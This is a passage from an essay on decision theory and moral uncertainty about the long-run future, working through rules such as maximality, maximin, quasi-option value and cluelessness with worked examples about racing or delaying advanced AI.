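None of these questions was about how misaligned AI compares with adversarial competition. A vote on the EA Forum in March 2025 came closer. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed that the next person or dollar would be better used to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to improve the futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a future in which AI killed every human but lived on could count as survival. Under this definition, most work on AI alignment counted as improving the future. At least one voter deliberately ignored the definition.

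Tremlett (2025) collected voters' reasons in *Discussion Thread*. A negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering matters, wanted to focus on improving lives. Michael St Jules saw no value in creating future beings for their own sake, but he gave priority to how well they would live because there could be astronomically many of them if humanity survives. Others expected the future to be bad on average, which could happen if people treated digital minds like today's farm animals.

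Many voters gave practical reasons for their votes. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much harder. Another doubted that the effects of trying to shape the future would last, but was certain that extinction would. Two people could therefore rank every future in the same order and still vote on opposite sides.

### Whether a ranking must be true for everyone

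So far, an absolute ranking has meant one without exceptions. In everyday speech, "absolute" can also mean true for everyone, whatever they value. Whether the ranking must also be absolute in that sense depends on what makes it true.

Moral realists think some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone believes or wants, so a true ranking is true even for people who reject it. If total utilitarianism is correct, those who put extinction first are mistaken, just as someone can be mistaken about the age of the universe. Surveys and votes could give some evidence of the right order, but even a unanimous vote could be wrong.

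Anti-realists think there are no such independent facts, so a ranking depends on what people value, or would value after reflection. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* argued that logic can help us pursue our deepest values but can't determine what they should be. On this view, a ranking holds for everyone only if everyone's values support it. People with different values may still agree on a lot. Another voter suggested that most moral systems favour avoiding extinction, if only because a morality has no influence once its followers are gone.

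Anti-realists may not even agree on how to classify a future. During the debate week, Tremlett considered counting a world run by AI as extinction unless the AI mattered morally. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this might be fine for realists, but that anti-realists could keep disagreeing about what counted as extinction.

If the anti-realists are right, a ranking could cover every possible future without being true for everyone. A total utilitarian could have a complete ranking with an empty galaxy near the bottom, while someone who gives suffering priority could have one with it at the top, and neither would be mistaken.

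## Choosing when the ranking has gaps

Governments and AI companies have to make choices that could shape the long-run future, even when nobody can say which of two futures would be better. Most rules for choosing with an incomplete ranking first replace it with a set of acceptable complete rankings. In the earlier model of freedom and equality, each weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6 produced one such ranking.

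### Four rules for three policies

Suppose a government can race to build advanced AI, delay, or hedge by doing a little of both. Suppose also that two complete rankings of futures are acceptable, and that each scores every policy by the expected value of the futures it could lead to.

| Policy | Score on ranking A | Score on ranking B | Lowest score | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
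| Race | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Delay | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hedge | 25 | 25 | 25 | 35 |

Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better on every acceptable ranking. No policy here beats another on both rankings, so maximality allows all three.

E-admissibility allows an option only if it is best on at least one ranking or on some mixture of them, meaning a weighted average of the scores. Delay is best on ranking A and Race is best on ranking B. If ranking A gets weight $w$ and ranking B gets the rest, then

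$$\text{Race} = 40 - 30w, \qquad \text{Delay} = 20 + 40w$$

The two are equal, at about 31.4, when $w$ is 2/7, and at any other weight one of them is worth more than that. Hedge is worth 25 at every weight, so it never comes first and E-admissibility excludes it. If Hedge scored 35 on both rankings, it would still come second on each, but it would be best on mixtures that give ranking A a weight between 1/6 and 3/8.

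Maximin selects the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is Hedge. A policy's regret on a ranking is how far it falls short of the best policy on that ranking, and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That policy is Delay, which is best on ranking A and falls 20 short of Race on ranking B.

Maximality and E-admissibility differ mainly over whether Hedge should be allowed. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) describes an option that comes second on both of two rankings. Stewart sees no need to allow this option just because the others are allowed, even though it is incomparable with each of them. But Mogensen (2019) points out in *Maximal cluelessness* that under E-admissibility, whether an option is allowed can depend on what else is available. Hedge would be best on ranking A if Delay were impossible, and best on ranking B if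 Race were impossible. So E-admissibility allows the government to choose Hedge over either rival alone, but not when both are available.

A coin toss between Race and Delay is worth 35 on ranking A and 30 on ranking B, more than Hedge on both. If the government is allowed to toss a coin, even maximality excludes Hedge. But neither Race nor Delay alone beats Hedge on both rankings, so anyone who accepts Negative Dominance, discussed earlier, must deny that the coin toss is better than Hedge.

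### What the scores have to share

Maximality and E-admissibility give the same answers whatever units each ranking uses, but the answers from maximin and minimax regret can change with the units. Suppose we multiply every score on ranking B by 10, which leaves that ranking's judgements unchanged. Race now scores 10 and 400, Delay scores 60 and 200, and Hedge scores 25 and 250. Maximin switches to Delay, and minimax regret switches to Race.

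The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that maximin requires only the order of the outcomes, whereas minimax regret also requires the distances between them. That is true when a single ranking covers every outcome. With several rankings, maximin requires comparing a score of 10 on one with a score of 25 on another. Minimax regret requires only a common unit. Adding 100 to every score on ranking B would therefore leave the minimax regret choice unchanged, but the maximin choice would again switch to Delay. Finding a common scale for different moral views is as hard here as it was when combining them.

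Maximality avoids this problem but can go wrong over a series of choices. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, which we can turn into two bills before a parliament. One bill is worth 15 on ranking A and −10 on ranking B, and the other is worth −10 on A and 15 on B. Passing both is therefore worth 5 on each ranking. Maximality allows the parliament to reject each bill when it comes up, and so to miss a guaranteed improvement. As with money pumps, the parliament can avoid the loss by planning ahead and voting on the bills as a package.

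Maximin would pass both bills if the parliament reasoned backward from the second vote. But it is extremely pessimistic, since it treats each option's lowest score as if it were correct. Stewart considers a compromise, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, that applies E-admissibility first and then maximin to the remaining options. In the example, Race and Delay both pass the first step, and maximin then selects Delay because its lowest score is 20, compared with 10 for Race. This limits the influence of pessimism, though the second step still needs a common scale.

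### Precaution with two candidates for the worst

Maximin is often proposed as a formal version of "better safe than sorry", but on its own it is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, based on ones that John Rawls proposed:

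- Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimates are very insecure.
- The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The possible results are realistic.

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, argues that climate change meets these conditions: some possible results are catastrophic, the chance of abrupt change is unknown, and stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production, so we would give up little.

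Advanced AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable results. It plausibly meets the one about probabilities, given how widely experts disagree about the danger. Under the last condition, being able to imagine a disaster isn't enough to justify precautions against it. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". It may exclude some of the stranger ways AI could go wrong.

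The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If value grows in proportion to resources, a near-best future is enormously better than a mediocre settlement, and anyone who holds that view has to care about the difference. People who think value has a low ceiling could care little about it, but they would still need a policy that guarantees an acceptable minimum. There may be no such policy, since even a long delay could end in misaligned AI or a war over the galaxy.

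Another problem arises if misaligned AI and adversarial competition are both candidates for the worst future and nobody can rank them. Suppose one policy risks only misaligned AI and another risks only a cruel victor in adversarial competition. Maximin compares policies by their worst cases, and neither of these is better than the other, so it gives no way to choose between the policies.

People can sometimes avoid the worst future without knowing which future is worst. If a third policy risks nothing worse than a mediocre treaty, its worst case is better than those of the other two policies on every ranking. And if one policy risks misaligned AI while another risks both misaligned AI and a cruel victor, the first policy's worst case is never worse than the second's. The difficulty arises only when policies exchange one danger for the other, which is also when the trade-off between the two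 worst futures matters most.

We could instead group all catastrophes together and minimise their total probability. Martin Peterson has shown that some precautionary principles of this kind conflict with other reasonable rules, and critics replied that his proofs assume everything can be compared. Stewart proves similar results without that assumption. For example, suppose two policies each have a 10% chance of catastrophe:

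| Policy | Chance of an empty galaxy | Chance of a galaxy of torment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |

A principle based only on the total has to allow both policies. But if torment is worse than emptiness, and it is better for the worse result to be less likely, then only Policy 1 is acceptable, even if other futures are incomparable. The contradiction disappears if these two catastrophes are themselves incomparable, but then the principle provides no guidance about which one to risk.

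### What waiting is worth

Much of the appeal of a long reflection is that it keeps options open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be valuable even to people who don't mind risk. This value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose a civilisation could settle distant stars under a permanent constitution. There is an even chance that the constitution would work well, which is worth 100, or badly, which is worth −60. Leaving the stars alone is worth 0. Settling now is worth

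$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-60) = 20$$

If a century of research would show whether the constitution works, the civilisation could settle only if the news was good. Waiting is then worth

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

so it pays as long as the delay costs less than 30. A planner who replaced the uncertain result with its average would see that 20 is more than 0 and settle at once. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

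Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. But perhaps people could learn how the constitution works only by trying it. In that case, a small settlement that they could later dissolve would be more useful than a century of waiting.

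If a free future and an equal future are incomparable in Raz's sense, waiting won't reveal which is better. Suppose a civilisation waits a century and then picks the free future anyway. If it loses something by waiting and learns nothing else, it would have done better on every acceptable ranking to pick the free future at the start.

Delay can have irreversible effects too. The expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year, and people who might have lived much longer with better medicine die during the delay. The OECD points out that costs can be as irreversible as benefits. A world authority with enough power to enforce a delay might never give that power up.

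A rival may also use the delay to make the decision. Let $r$ be the chance that a rival settles the stars first, and let $R$ be the expected value of what the rival would do. If waiting has no other cost, it is worth

$$(1-r) \times 50 + rR$$

If $R$ is −60, waiting is better than settling now as long as $r$ is below about 27%. If $R$ is −1,000, because the rival is cruel, $r$ must be below about 3%. But if the rival would do exactly what the civilisation would have done, $R$ is 20, and waiting is better unless the rival is certain to move first. The danger of waiting therefore depends on both how likely the rival is to move first and how much worse its choice would be.

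### Gaps in values and gaps in beliefs

So far, the rankings in the set have differed about what is valuable. People may also agree completely about value and lack precise probabilities. Suppose Race is worth 100 if alignment is easy and −20 if it is hard, while Delay is worth −60 if alignment is easy, because a rival wins, and 100 if it is hard. Hedge is worth 25 either way. If the evidence allows a probability of either 25% or 50% that alignment is easy, the expected values are the same as before:

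| Policy | 25% chance that alignment is easy | 50% chance that alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 40 |
| Delay | 60 | 20 |
| Hedge | 25 | 25 |

The four rules give the same answers as before, but this gap is different. All the scores now measure the same values, so they share the common scale that maximin and minimax regret require. Evidence can also close this gap. If research settled the probability at 30%, Delay would be worth 52 and Race only 16. No experiment on AI systems could settle a disagreement about the value of freedom.

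In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a bet that shows how people behave when they don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" to win the same amount. The first preference makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. Maximality permits this pattern, which Mogensen counts in its favour.

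Both kinds of gap can occur together. With two acceptable sets of values and two acceptable probabilities, the government has four rankings of its policies. Maximality rules out a policy only if another policy ranks above it in all four, so it rules out fewer policies when there are more gaps.

### Cluelessness

Mogensen argues that the gaps in our beliefs are large enough to cast doubt even on comparisons that seem easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets that, by one estimate, save one young child's life for about every $4,500 spent. The second charity seems to do far more good, but its effects extend beyond the child.

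Saving children might make the future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on the environment. Each of these could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Suppose extinction would prevent $10^{32}$ future lives, as in the earlier estimate for a civilisation that settles the stars. A change in the risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point then amounts to

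$$10^{-20} \times 10^{32} = 10^{12} \text{ lives}$$

A trillion lives matter far more than one, and nobody knows whether the change would be up or down.

If we had no reason to expect one direction over the other, we could let the two possibilities cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves suggested in 2016 that a rational person might respond with a range of probabilities. Mogensen adds a rule called maximality, under which someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity if even one acceptable set of probabilities favours Make-A-Wish. Mogensen can't prove that the range must be wide enough to include such a set, and relies on intuition instead.

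Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-run future are safer, since nobody can observe whether they work. A campaign to slow AI might prevent a takeover or hand the lead to someone cruel. Precise probabilities would let us weigh such effects. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) assumes them and models how our influence on the world fades over time. The case for focusing on the far future often holds, but under some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny chances of astronomically large benefits.

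DiGiovanni (2026) takes the worry further in *Cluelessness*, arguing that impartial concern for the good never favours one action over another. We haven't thought of many of the ways our actions could matter, and we understand the others only in outline. To prefer one action for its total effects, we need some reason to think that an ideally informed version of ourselves would expect more good from it, and DiGiovanni thinks we never have one. The unknown effects don't simply cancel out, because each new discovery changes what we should expect from those still unknown.

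### Does maximality permit too much?

Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out maximality, and still leans towards the usual view that some charities do far more good than others. Many people will take the result about Make-A-Wish as a reason to reject either maximality or the wide range of probabilities.

E-admissibility permits the same choices as maximality when there are only two options, but with more options it could exclude Make-A-Wish. For instance, if saving lives did harm by increasing the population, paying for family planning might do more good than granting wishes. Make-A-Wish would never be best if there were an alternative like this for every way the bed nets could do harm, but Mogensen isn't sure that there is.

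Another objection is that the verdict can depend on exactly which probabilities we accept. Suppose 999 acceptable sets of probabilities favour one policy, and a single extreme one slightly favours another. Maximality allows both policies, but if we drop the extreme set, it forbids the second. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so the verdict can depend on an arbitrary boundary. Giving less weight to less plausible probabilities would avoid this. Choosing the weights may be just as arbitrary, but a small change in a weight would rarely reverse a strong verdict.

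The argument may also prove too much. In a 2019 comment on the EA Forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Halstead objected that it would apply to self-interest as well, yet nobody concludes that they may as well walk into traffic. DiGiovanni replies that we understand traffic well and have long experience of it, whereas new considerations keep reversing our views about how to improve the whole future. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that long-run judgements are worthless. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes this point, arguing that a very hard question may still have reasonable answers and that it is too early to say nobody could find one.

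*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* rejects the demand for a total and recommends starting with the reasons for and against each action. For example, someone might support safety tests because they catch dangerous systems. DiGiovanni would ask why that reason should outweigh all the effects nobody has examined.

One commenter on *Cluelessness* thinks none of this should change what anyone does. If the argument is right, nothing is better than anything else, and if it is wrong, we should do what we would have done anyway. This reasoning works only if we already know what we should do if the argument is wrong, and DiGiovanni points out that the answer depends on where it goes wrong. Near-term causes such as bed nets look best if we may set aside the effects we are clueless about, but if we should make a best guess about everything, we have to include the strangest possibilities too.

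Even if DiGiovanni is right, people have reasons to act that don't depend on total effects, such as honesty and compassion. A diplomat could refuse to lie about a treaty on AI without knowing how the lie would affect the next million years.
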